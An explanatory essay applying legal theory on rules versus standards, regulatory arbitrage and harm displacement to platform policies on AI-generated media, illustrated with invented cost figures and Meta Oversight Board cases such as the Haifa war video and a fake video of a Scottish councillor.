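# Narrow category rules and general standards for AI-generated media on platforms

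## Rules, standards and avoidance: what legal theory predicts

Platforms and legislatures generally control AI-made images, video and audio either by writing a precise rule for one kind of content or by setting a policy for all content and judging each case. If a platform bans unlabelled AI-made video of armed conflict, the ban does not cover an AI-made video of a dam bursting above a city, because the video shows no war. A general ban on harmful deception might cover it, provided that someone notices the video in time and judges it both deceptive and harmful.

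Synthetic media usually means images, video or audio that someone has made or substantially altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person. The choice in the dam example is much older than synthetic media. Lawyers call a command a rule when its author fixes its content before anyone acts, as in "remove within 48 hours". They call it a standard when someone decides its content afterwards, case by case, as in "do not materially deceive the public". *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the usual example of speeding. Under a 65 mph limit, only the car's speed matters, while under a law against driving faster than is reasonable, a court must also consider the road, the conditions and anything else that bears on reasonableness.

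The war-footage ban is a rule that covers a single topic, which makes it a narrow category rule. The ban on harmful deception is a general standard because it covers all topics and somebody has to apply it by judgement. Legal theorists have fairly definite expectations about what each form costs and what mistakes it produces, and tax lawyers in particular know a good deal about how people get round precise rules.

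### How a platform enforces a policy

Enforcement starts with finding the post, through user reports or software that scans uploads. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes three generations of this software. The earliest filters matched posts against lists of banned words. Anyone could see why a post had been removed, but users could evade the filters with creative misspellings, and the filters could catch harmless technical terms that matched a slur. Next came classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to estimate whether a new post breaks the policy. More recently, platforms have begun to use large language models, which can take the policy text as input and classify a post without a large stock of labelled examples.

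Facebook has shifted much of its hate speech detection to software. In 2017 AI found 24% of the hate speech that the company removed; by November 2020 it found 94.7%. For April to June 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported that it had found 87.5% of the hateful posts it acted on before any user reported them. These are all shares of the content the company acted on, so they don't measure how much hate speech went undetected. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports for less severe content, but would keep scanning proactively for content such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams.

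*Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, Wu's 2019 essay on hate speech control at Twitter and Facebook, describes a hybrid system in which machines make the routine decisions and people decide the hard cases. Hard cases are those in which the edge of a rule is unclear, two rules contradict each other, or enforcing a rule would conflict with another principle. Some policies are escalation-only, meaning that the company lets only its specialist staff apply them, not ordinary reviewers or automated systems.

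If the decision goes against the post, the company can remove it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or leave it up with a label, and it can also penalise the account. The poster may appeal. At Meta the final appeal is to the Oversight Board, which the company created and whose rulings on individual posts it must follow. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post and to run a complaints system. The enforcement cost of a policy is the total cost of writing it, finding possible breaches, deciding them and correcting mistakes.

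A classifier trained on war footage may well give the dam video a low score, and user reports come in only after people have watched it. A reviewer who sees only the clip cannot tell whether a dam has burst. The general standard formally covers the video, but how much that helps depends on how quickly the company can learn what happened at the dam.

### Topic, timing and technique

Writing a deepfake policy involves three separate choices: which topics to cover, whether to fix the policy's content in advance or leave that to whoever applies it, and whether to cover only AI-made content or anything with the same effect. But people who argue about deepfake policy often treat "narrow", "precise" and "about AI" as a single package. A technology-neutral policy treats content the same whether AI, ordinary editing or a false caption produced it.

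Four sample policies show how the choices come apart.

| Sample policy | Topics | When someone settles its content | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove AI-made video of armed conflict that carries no label | One | Before the act | AI only |
| Do not post media that deceives the public in a harmful way | All | After the act | Any |
| Label every AI-made image, video and audio clip | All | Before the act | AI only |
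| Remove a sexual image within 48 hours when the person shown in it did not consent and asks for removal | One | Before the act | Any |

The labelling duty is a general rule. It covers every topic, as the deception ban does, but a poster knows beforehand exactly what to do. A law against "materially deceptive" deepfakes of election candidates is a narrow standard, because it covers one topic and one technique but leaves a court to work out afterwards what counts as material deception.

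A rule limited to certain topics lets through misleading videos on other topics. A rule limited to certain techniques lets through ten-year-old footage of a real explosion with a caption that places it in this week's war, which may fool as many people as an AI-made video would. Meta's 2020 rule had this second gap because it covered only AI-made video that put words in a person's mouth, and X's 2026 rule on AI videos of armed conflict has it too. If rule-writers instead leave the content open, the maker of a satirical clip cannot be sure beforehand whether it is allowed.

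Timing is also a matter of degree. Korobkin treats rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum, and his examples apply well to platforms. A rule that gives custody to the mother unless she is addicted to drugs is more complicated than one without the exception, but it is still a rule, because the parents can look up the exception. Exceptions that judges invent as they go push a rule towards the standard end, and a rule that officials enforce rarely or at random has in effect become a standard.

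Standards can also turn into rules through precedent. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats and a court holds that an unheated flat is not habitable. Once later courts rely on that ruling instead of reconsidering the question, the standard contains a small rule about heating. A platform's general ban on deception will probably develop in the same way. Reviewers need consistent answers, so somebody writes down that AI-made footage of an emergency in progress counts as harmful. More such answers are added, and after a few years the one-sentence ban comes with a long internal rulebook.

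### What each form costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards over the life of a law. Rules typically cost more to create. Standards tend to cost more later on, both for people working out what they may do and for adjudicators judging what they did. Kaplow also argues that when people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to something they are thinking of doing, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

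Korobkin describes the public cost of rules as front-loaded and that of standards as back-loaded. Before setting a speed limit, a legislature has to consider different speeds on wet and dry roads. Traffic courts then have very little to decide, and the initial expense is spread across every later case. Under a standard, adjudicators have to match the same facts to the same consequences again and again. Rules therefore work well where near-identical disputes keep coming up, and standards work well where disputes are rare or differ a great deal from one another.

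In an example with invented figures, a platform can write a detailed rule on AI-made disaster footage for $2,000,000, which covers research, consultation, drafting and training, and then apply it for $0.05 a decision. Or it can adopt a one-paragraph standard for $100,000 and spend $2 a decision, because a person has to look into each case. For n decisions, the rule costs 2,000,000 + 0.05n dollars and the standard costs 100,000 + 2n dollars. The rule becomes cheaper after about 974,000 decisions.

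Now suppose an AI reviewer can apply the standard for $0.10 per decision. The difference per decision shrinks from $1.95 to $0.05, and the threshold rises to 1,900,000 / 0.05, or 38 million decisions. A platform with billions of daily users might still reach that on a busy topic. Most others would not, so writing the rule would no longer save them money.

The rule's five cents deserve some suspicion as well. Rules are cheap to apply because the adjudicator only has to check whether certain facts are present, and in traffic law a radar gun does the checking. "AI-made" is a much harder fact to establish. Some files carry a reliable record of their origin, for instance through Content Credentials, an industry standard that attaches signed provenance data to a media file. Without one, a reviewer has to infer the origin from the picture or from other clues. If the inference costs another $1.50,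 the rule costs $1.55 a decision against $2 for the standard with human reviewers, and the threshold moves from 974,000 to about 4.2 million. Against an AI reviewer at $0.10 the rule never catches up. So a trigger that sounds precise but that nobody can check cheaply gives away a large part of what a rule is for. (The same technology may eventually make origin cheap to check, in which case the five cents would be about right again.)

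Rules cost more over time because they need updating as circumstances change. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that gets cheaper every year. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting the device may be sensible one year and wrong the next, and changing the rule costs money. A standard that requires every precaution worth its cost stays right without being changed. AI media tools change faster than most safety devices, so a rule that defined a deepfake by the kind of software used to make it would need rewriting with each generation of tools, unlike a ban on deceiving viewers.

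Standards also have an advantage when the regulator does not know how much compliance will cost and firms can adjust cheaply. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models this situation. Under a rule, the regulator commits to a level of care in advance. Under a standard, firms act first, and the regulator learns something about their costs from what they do and sets a better requirement. Firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust. But under a standard, unlike a rule, a firm that is large relative to the market will choose its early conduct to influence the eventual requirement. Kotowski and colleagues had financial regulation in mind, but a law telling platforms to take "reasonable steps" against deepfakes would raise the same concern, since a few very large companies would supply most of the conduct from which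 the regulator learned what was reasonable.

### Mistakes, and how much detail can prevent them

The calculations so far do not account for whether the decisions are right. Relative to its purpose, a rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. The ban on unlabelled AI video of armed conflict covers a museum's reconstruction of Waterloo if the museum forgets the label, but it does not cover the dam case.

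Standards do not necessarily avoid such errors, even though a judge applying one can look at everything relevant. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A rule can include exceptions for satire, historical reconstruction and news reports about the fake itself, and it is still a rule because anyone can read the exceptions before posting. A hurried reviewer who applies the deception ban by glancing at the caption is using a very crude test, whatever the policy allows the reviewer to consider. Someone who compares a crude rule with a careful standard and credits the whole difference to the form has confused the level of detail with the form.

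Drafters of detailed rules have to foresee each exception, users have to learn it, and evaders can pretend to qualify for it. Keydar and colleagues describe an ongoing disagreement among legal scholars about how detailed rules should be. Some hold that standards fit the particular case better and so avoid over- and under-inclusion. Others hold that a precise and detailed provision deters the right people, because it makes bad conduct more likely to be illegal and good conduct less likely to be. Which view is right depends on the facts of a given topic, but the two sides disagree mainly about how much a drafter can foresee. AI media tools change every few months, so drafters can probably foresee less than the second view requires.

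The invented example changes if each wrong decision also does $1 of damage on average, whether it removes a harmless video or leaves up a harmful one. If the crude rule gets 10% of cases wrong and human reviewers applying the standard get 4% wrong, the rule costs $0.15 a decision and the standard $2.04. The threshold hardly changes, at about 1,005,000 decisions. Errors matter far more once AI has made decisions cheap. An AI reviewer that errs in 4% of cases applies the standard for $0.14 a decision, so the standard is cheaper than the rule at every volume. If the AI errs in 12% of cases, the standard costs $0.22 and the rule is cheaper above about 27 million decisions. The choice then depends almost entirely on error rates, which platforms rarely publish in a form that would let an outsider do this calculation.

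Most of the damage from errors falls on people other than the platform, such as the residents below the dam who panic or the satirist who loses a harmless clip. A company that minimises its own costs will therefore set the dollar figure per error too low, and will tend to choose a cruder policy than the public would want.

### Avoidance

With a clear rule, satirists know what is safe to post, but people who want to deceive also know exactly how close to the line they can go. Keydar and colleagues note that some scholars consider the vagueness of standards a virtue because people who cannot see the line stay further away from it.

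Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form of an activity, but not its substance, to escape a rule. Victor Fleischer, a tax scholar, developed a theory of it. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer: Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), the opportunity comes from a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to remove the regulatory cost while leaving the underlying economics much the same. Tax shelters and shadow banking work this way. So does a creator who switches from fake war videos to frightening fakes of bursting dams when a new rule covers the war videos, and still earns money from views.

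Elizabeth Pollman, writing on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2019), asked why people do not escape rules more often if escape is so easy. She started from the constraints that Fleischer had identified: legal limits, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. Most of these look weak for fake media. A tax shelter needs lawyers, accountants and counterparties, who charge fees and have reputations to lose, whereas a new fake needs only a new prompt and can be posted from an anonymous account with no professional standing. The constraints do apply to posters who use their own names and plan to keep operating, such as established advertisers, political campaigns and news organisations. Narrow rules are therefore likely to work fairly well against them and poorly against throwaway accounts.

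Tax law has long dealt with avoidance, and one of its remedies is to keep a clear rule and back it with a general standard. David Weisbach argued for this approach in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). When rules stand alone, taxpayers exploit their edges, legislators add more rules to close each gap, and the tax code grows. An anti-avoidance standard lets officials and courts disregard arrangements that satisfy the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. The rules can then stay simple because their drafters no longer have to anticipate every trick, and ordinary taxpayers can follow them without having to deal with the standard.

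On 21 April 2026 a US federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, applied this remedy against the company Liberty Global in a dispute over a restructuring. Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that several of the transactions had no economic meaning apart from their intended tax benefits. This was fatal to the deduction under the economic substance doctrine, an anti-avoidance standard that Congress has written into the tax code. The company lost a $2.4 billion deduction and faced a 40% penalty, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary, *In Liberty Global the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion*. The court held that the doctrine is relevant at least whenever a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the code for a benefit that Congress did not intend. Other courts have differed over whether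 a judge must first decide that the doctrine is relevant, and if so how. That uncertainty is a drawback of the standard, but it also makes the standard effective, because a planner who has read every word of the code still cannot be sure that a scheme is safe.

A platform could copy the design by removing unlabelled AI video of armed conflict and letting specialist staff remove other media posted to achieve the same deception while escaping the rule. If, in the invented example, specialists spent $200 on one case in every 10,000, the backstop would add two cents to the average decision. Intent would be hard to prove, because an anonymous account leaves only a video and perhaps a posting history, whereas Liberty Global left documents and argued its case before two courts. Nobody can infer an intent to evade the rule from a single clip. The backstop therefore suits repeat offenders, whose posts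 form a pattern, and posts with very large audiences, where enough is at stake to justify the effort.

### Where the blocked harm goes

Arbitrage is something a person does. Displacement is the result across the whole system: harm that a policy blocks in one place and that reappears elsewhere. It can reappear:

- on another topic, when the maker of war fakes turns to floods and plane crashes;
- in another format, when a ban on video leads someone to clone a voice or fake a still photograph instead;
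- by another technique, when a false caption on real footage replaces the AI-made clip;
- on another platform, when the same file goes up on a service that has no such rule.

The ways a person can avoid a rule depend mainly on what they want. A creator who wants views can change the topic and lose nothing. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner with a fake sexual image cannot change the topic, so he has to use another platform or technique. A swindler who impersonates a banker will go wherever the victims are. Theory therefore predicts that people seeking money from attention will switch topics often, and that people with a particular target will do so much less.

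Criminologists have debated for decades whether measures such as better locks and street lighting prevent burglary or only displace it to other streets. Some burglars do move, but crime can also fall in neighbouring streets that the measure never covered, which researchers call diffusion of benefits. This may happen because offenders don't know how far the measure reaches, or because the whole area starts to look like too much trouble. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures in 2009 and found displacement in 26% of their observations and diffusion in 27%. A rule on war videos could have a similar spillover if it drives out accounts that post fakes of every sort, or if the penalty makes creators more careful in general. However, the findings on burglary may be too hopeful here, because a burglar who moves has to travel and learn new streets, while a person who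 posts fakes does not.

Let B be the harm that a policy blocks, d the share of the blocked activity that moves elsewhere, and h how harmful the moved activity is compared with the original. The net benefit is B(1 − d·h). If a rule blocks 100 units of harm, 60% of the activity moves, and the moved activity is half as harmful, the net benefit is 100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 70. The rule still prevents most of the harm even though more than half of the activity moves elsewhere.

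Displacement wipes out the benefit only if d·h reaches 1. Since d cannot exceed 1, the displaced harm must be at least as bad as the original. If 60% of the harm moves and becomes twice as bad, the same rule leaves the world 20 units worse off. People might, for example, move from a service where others would have corrected the fake to a closed group where nobody does. They might also replace AI clips with real footage and false captions, which viewers could find more convincing. Diffusion adds to the benefit, so if the rule also prevents 10 units of harm nearby, the 70 becomes 80. Enforcement costs and the harm from wrongly removed posts must still be subtracted from the total.

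Under the formula, a general standard can do worse than a narrow rule. A ban on all harmful deception leaves users no permitted substitute on the same platform, so its d should be lower. But its B may also be lower if reviewers are slow or reluctant to call something deceptive. Suppose the standard blocks 50 units, and 20% of that moves to other platforms and is half as harmful. The net benefit is 45, against 70 for the leaky rule. The case for a broad policy therefore depends on how often the company enforces it.

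Evidence on d is hard to get. The number of war videos a platform reports removing is evidence about B at most. Estimating d requires counting fakes on other topics, in other formats and on other services, before and after the rule. It also requires adjusting for the news in that period, since a flood prompts flood fakes whether or not there is a rule about wars. Saying that people will just move elsewhere doesn't help either, because it gives no estimate of d or h.

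### When AI applies the policy

Keydar and colleagues doubt the assumption made so far, that a policy worded like a rule works like one, and they use Facebook's hate speech policy to explain why. In 2011 the policy was about 50 words long and amounted to a request for mutual respect and a warning not to single people out by race, religion and similar traits. It grew to about 300 words by May 2018 and about 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta's changes of January 2025 cut it to roughly 1,300. Along the way the company published the internal guidelines its reviewers used, defined terms such as "slur" and "harmful stereotypes", and wrote exceptions, for instance for people who quote a slur to condemn it. The written policy thus moved most of the way from standard to rule.

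Enforcement moved in the other direction, from word filters to large language models. A word filter is about as rule-like as a tool can be, while a language model can use context to flag a coded phrase that no list contains or allow a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Keydar and colleagues call this "rules by the millions" because the model has learned an enormous number of small patterns, each a little like a rule, and combines them in a way that nobody can trace. The result resembles a standard from the outside, but no person is weighing one value against another, and the explanation the model generates for a verdict may not reflect what produced it.

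They illustrate the point with a small experiment on Google's Gemini. The prompt gave the model a fixed definition of hate speech and asked it to classify a claim, familiar from antisemitic propaganda, about Jewish ownership of American media. Gemini classified the claim as hate speech when it had no attribution, as not hate speech when it began with "According to NYT", and as hate speech again when it was attributed to Steve Bannon. The verdict can therefore depend on the identity of the speaker, which was not part of the definition in the prompt, though three inputs to one model cannot show how often such reversals happen or how Meta's own systems behave. The issue is also practical, because Meta announced in May 2025 that it was testing language models trained on its Community Standards, that they did better than people in some policy areas, and that it was already using them to clear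 posts from review queues.

Kaplow's analysis groups together two burdens of a standard, one on the adjudicator and one on the person trying to comply. AI brings the adjudicator's cost close to that of applying a rule, which is why the threshold in the invented example rose to 38 million decisions. It does nothing comparable for users, who still cannot tell beforehand how the model will judge a post and must spend time afterwards appealing a decision that is hard to explain. Even a precise rule gives users less certainty than its wording suggests if a language model applies it.

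Companies can bring the model closer to the rule's text by training it on many examples that apply the rule literally. But Keydar and colleagues point out that heavy training of this kind removes the sensitivity to context that made the model worth using. Oversight has not caught up either. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, Facebook argued that it was irrelevant whether software or a person had removed the post, and that the Board should look at the outcome. The Digital Services Act covers enforcement as well as policy wording, but it offers platforms little guidance on closing the gap between them.

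AI enforcement can also make rules harder to avoid. A misspelling that gets past a word filter will often fail against a language model, and a model that applies a rule on war footage may catch a thinly disguised variant that the drafters did not foresee. The model may also remove footage of a real earthquake because the ruined streets look like a battlefield. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave this general kind of over-enforcement as a reason for the 2025 changes.

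Hate speech is in one respect easier to judge than synthetic media. Most of what a reviewer needs to judge an insult is in the post and its surroundings, but whether a video deceives people depends on what happened in the world, and the file may contain no trace of that. A model can apply the standard "deceives the public" to the dam video for ten cents, but a correct answer requires a report from the dam.

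## Meta's manipulated-media policy, 2020 to 2026

Meta has governed manipulated media first with a narrow rule and then with a general standard, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals, has reviewed its decisions under both. The Board questions Meta about the posts it reviews and publishes much of what it learns. But it picks difficult or important cases, so its decisions are good evidence of how enforcement goes wrong but not of how often it does.

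### The 2020 rule and the altered Biden video

In January 2020 Facebook adopted a rule for removing deepfakes. It covered only videos that AI had created or altered, that showed a person saying words they never said, and that could mislead an average user into believing the video was authentic. A post that failed any of these conditions stayed up unless it broke another policy.

In May 2023 a user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden that met almost none of the policy's conditions for removal. The original footage showed Biden in October 2022, when he went to vote in the midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers, and he placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. The clip looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her chest inappropriately, and the caption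 called him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post as hate speech, and Meta closed the report automatically. That user appealed, first to Meta, where a human reviewer left the post up, and then to the Oversight Board.

On 5 February 2024, in *Altered Video of President Biden*, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision. It found that Meta had applied its rule correctly, because the editor had not used AI, the clip did not show Biden saying anything he hadn't said, and the loop was too obvious to fool an average user. But the Board called the policy incoherent and said it should depend on the harm a video might do, for example to an election, rather than on how the video was made.

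The rule was too narrow. It would have allowed a cloned voice because the rule covered only video, and an AI video of a candidate taking a bribe because the candidate said nothing. The Board wanted Meta to cover both. It also saw no reason to treat deepfakes differently from "cheap fakes", which are media altered by simpler methods. Most phones can edit video, and the experts the Board consulted broadly agreed that such edits are common and not necessarily less misleading. Meta had also published the policy in two places with different wording, so people who looked it up could find different versions.

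The narrow wording had the advantage of keeping deletions to a small class of cases. Deletion is a heavy penalty for a doctored clip that may be satire or ordinary political abuse. The Board addressed the same concern by changing the penalty. It judges Meta by a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and intrude no more than necessary. Stopping people from being misled is not a legitimate aim on its own. The Board therefore recommended that Meta define the harms it wanted to prevent, stop deleting manipulated media that broke no other rule, and label it instead.

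The Oversight Board also thought labels might be easier to apply in large numbers than ratings from Meta's outside fact-checkers, whose coverage it said varies with language and market. This prediction matters for what came later because it depended on Meta being able to attach labels with little effort.

### From removal to labels

Meta accepted much of this in April 2024. In *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*, it agreed that giving people context was now better than removing content, and promised to label a wider range of video, audio and images. The label first read "Made with AI" and now reads "AI Info".

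The policy that replaced the 2020 rule is part of Meta's Misinformation Community Standard. It covers photorealistic images and video, and realistic-sounding audio, that were digitally created or altered. If such a post breaks no other rule, Meta leaves it up, and may add a label when it sees a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something important. Users must disclose when they post such video or audio, and may face penalties if they don't.

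Meta widened the policy's scope and weakened its remedy at the same time. The new policy covers every format and any digital technique, which makes it close to technology-neutral. It still doesn't cover genuine old footage with a false caption. Fact-checkers handle such footage outside the United States. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections.

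In practice there are three labels, and the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* sets out how they differ.

| Label | Conditions | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | Meta detects industry-standard AI indicators in an image, or the poster discloses the use of AI | Software |
| High Risk | The post creates a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter, and reliable indicators point to digital creation or alteration | In-house policy teams, after human review |
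| High Risk AI | The post meets the High Risk conditions, and reliable indicators point to AI | In-house policy teams, after human review |

Meta's AI Info label is close to a rule, and software can apply it, but only to still images. The Board had learned this in an earlier case about an alleged recording of a call to rig elections in Iraqi Kurdistan. The software reads metadata that many AI image generators embed in their files, but some generators embed none, and users can easily strip it out before posting. For video and audio, the label depends on the poster disclosing the use of AI.

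The two High Risk labels are escalation-only, probably because ordinary reviewers with a queue to clear could not apply the test consistently. Somebody has to find reliable evidence that the file is fake, which may come from a news report, a detection model, a forensic expert or a fact-checker who can give a technical basis for the finding. The same person must then decide whether the deception is material, whether the subject is of public importance and whether the risk is particularly high. Putting a High Risk label on a politician's genuine video would also be an embarrassing mistake. The number of labels therefore depends on how much time a small staff has and on whether anyone sends them the post.

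Neither label reduces a post's distribution or removes it from recommendations. A user who tries to share a labelled post may see a pop-up, which may discourage some sharing.

After former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was extradited to the International Criminal Court in March 2025, a Facebook user shared protest footage that someone had paired with pro-Duterte chants. In *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label*, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up but found that it needed the High Risk label, which can apply whether or not AI was used. The video was nearly identical to others that fact-checkers had already examined. The Board also asked Meta to explain its labels publicly. In March 2026, the only detailed public description of the three labels was still in the Board's decisions, and Meta's own rules did not give the full criteria.

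### The Haifa video

On 13 June 2025 Israel launched air strikes on Iranian nuclear and military sites, and Iran replied with missiles against Israeli cities. Two days later a Facebook page with 161,000 followers that presented itself as a news source posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down" across the picture. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The video closely resembled one from TikTok that fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse (AFP) had identified as false and AI-generated. The Facebook video got more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that AI had made it.

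Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not give it enough priority for human review. On the day it was posted, a misinformation classifier also put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more material than fact-checkers can review.

The labels failed because of how they were designed. Meta could not attach AI Info to a video automatically, and the page had not disclosed anything. A High Risk label needed an escalation that never happened. Meta's policy teams examined the post only after the Board had selected the case. In November 2025, Meta defended leaving the post up in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), arguing that its misinformation policy calls for removal only where there is a risk of imminent physical harm or interference with political processes. The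 policy teams also decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent, since the war had ended on 24 June.

Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol, which lets the company respond to a conflict with extra resources, was active for both countries. Meta had also designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. But the protocol did not change the automated moderation systems, which assessed the Haifa post with their usual models and thresholds. Meta also had no fact-checkers in Iran, though it had them in Israel and the Philippines.

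In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have put a High Risk AI label on the video, though it did not think Meta should have removed it. The video exaggerated the damage and must have distressed people who believed it, but the Board saw no sign that it would lead to violence. It thought the deception was plain enough for Meta to notice, given the "Live now" text, the page posing as a news outlet, AFP's findings and the unrealistic white birds flying through the shot. Weeks after the original post, the Board's researchers found several versions of the video and screenshots from it on Meta's platforms, all unlabeled.

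When a fact-checker rates a post as false, Meta extends the rating to identical and near-identical copies. The Board thought the Haifa post's text overlay, a line of bad English, may have been enough to exclude it from that group. If so, the person who added the text avoided the match, perhaps unintentionally. Unlike a High Risk AI label, a "false" rating reduces a post's distribution, so Meta's older, general system for handling falsehoods had a stronger effect than the label it had designed for fake media. Some Board members concluded that Meta should demote High Risk posts or stop recommending them, at least during armed conflict.

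The video did eventually come down, though indirectly. The Board asked Meta who was behind the page, and the company investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its identity, one because it belonged to the owner of a disabled account and one for engagement abuse under the spam policy. This also removed the page and its posts. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme, which lets viewers pay creators.

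These rules concern the conduct of accounts, not AI or war, and would have applied equally if the page had posted genuine footage from another city. They also deal with displacement better than a label does, because a person who has lost the page cannot switch to posting fake floods to the same 161,000 followers, though he can start a new page with none.

The wide scope of the 2024 policy was an improvement in this case. The 2020 rule would have missed the Haifa video because nobody speaks in it, while the current policy plainly covers it. The failure came in the step between finding a post and judging it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 posts in a month deserve a High Risk label, that 1% of them reach the policy teams, and that the teams label 90% of those. Viewers then see 90 labels. Eliminating the teams' mistakes would add 10 labels, while raising the share of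 posts that reach them to 5% would add 360.

Meta has not published the real figures. The Board asked it to report how many of these labels it attached in each quarter of 2026, and said that lacking a matching count of unlabelled posts did not justify withholding the number.

### The councillor and the campaigner

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an album about a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. In one video, apparently AI-generated, she seems to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". A caption accused her, without evidence, of tax evasion. The album also contained an apparently real photograph of her and other women holding anti-far-right protest signs, along with the women's names.

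The album and video got just over 5,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), two people reported the video, one of them the councillor. No person at Meta reviewed it, even after both appealed. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), citing the full decision, reports that the councillor had also complained to law enforcement.

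Once the Board took the case, Meta went through its policies and found that none applied. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) gives the reasons:

- The bullying and harassment policy bans "unwanted manipulated imagery" of certain people, such as private adults, but not of adult public figures.
- The hateful conduct policy did not apply because Meta took the words as a claim about what some refugees do, and not as a statement that refugees in general are criminals.
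- The misinformation policy requires removal only for a risk of imminent physical harm or interference with political processes.
- The video did not merit a label either, since it seemed "intended for comedic effect" and so was unlikely to deceive the public.

Meta also told the Board that no election or crisis was imminent and that few people had engaged with the post, according to Bot Mutiny. None of these considerations appears in the published test. They look like the internal answers that tend to build up around any standard, as court rulings on unheated flats build up around the word "habitable". The point about comedy has already become routine, and Meta refused a label in almost the same words in *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician*. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) objected in that case that neither satirical intent nor distance from an election should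 exempt a post, and that Meta should label any post with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

Reach seems a particularly poor criterion for local politics. Five thousand views is a small number nationally, but those viewers could include a good share of the people who follow a council.

On 17 September 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision. A majority held that the video was hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of predatory sexual crime. A minority thought that its target was the politician and her supposed views, and that political speech should be harder to remove. If the video had not been hate speech, most members would have left it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI Info label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because the harm was grave and partly because Meta applies few AI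 labels in practice.

The usual case for labels is that they intrude less than removal and work well enough. If Meta hardly ever attaches them, the choice is between removing the content and doing nothing, which strengthens the case for removal.

The video was removed because of what it alleged about refugees. The fact that it was fake was not grounds for removal, and the Board agreed with Meta that the councillor, as an elected official, had less protection from harassment than a private person. Under the majority's reasoning, a fake video of her promising to close the local library would have received a label at most.

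The other ruling of that day concerned a private individual. A young woman had given a news interview as a volunteer for a group that campaigns on health education for women and girls from ethnic minority backgrounds. She then faced widespread abuse about her appearance, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Analyze AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner*. The video before the Board was an altered version of the interview, in which she appeared to announce her appointment to an official health role and then give advice on staying in shape while eating junk food. Manipulated images and videos mocking her had tens of millions of views across the internet, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian.

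Meta left this video up too, although the woman in it was not an elected official. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the post contained no statement that she was physically inferior, and that the ban on unwanted manipulated imagery does not cover fabricated actions or conduct. The Board found that the video broke the bullying policy and ordered its removal. It also recommended that Meta widen its definition of such imagery to include deepfakes of private people saying or doing things they never said or did.

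The same protection failed the councillor because of who she was and the campaigner because of what the video showed her doing. "Unwanted manipulated imagery" sounds like a general standard, and a private person would expect it to cover a fake video of her that she did not want. Meta applied it with unstated limits that made it a narrow rule. The rule was also badly targeted, because faking someone's conduct is one of the most obvious uses of a video generator.

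The 2020 rule might have helped the councillor more. The video was realistic, apparently AI-made, and showed her saying words she had never said, and the penalty under that rule was removal. Meta could still have argued that an average user would recognise the video as a joke, and the rule would not have helped if nobody reviewed the reports. But replacing a narrow rule with a general standard can leave some people with less protection. The test in Meta's 2024 policy is whether the public is at risk of deception, and someone humiliated by a fake in front of a few thousand neighbours may not meet it.

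### Whether AI needs a policy of its own

The Board's remedy for failures like these includes a separate policy for AI-generated content. This seems to contradict its complaint in the Biden case that Meta's rule depended too much on the technique used to make the content. Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) take that complaint further in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, arguing that platforms do not need special policies for AI-made material because its harms, such as incitement, harassment and fraud, are of kinds that platforms already recognise. They argue that generative AI makes the problem much bigger without changing what is wrong with the content, so platforms should improve their general rules and enforce them whether a person or a machine produced the post.

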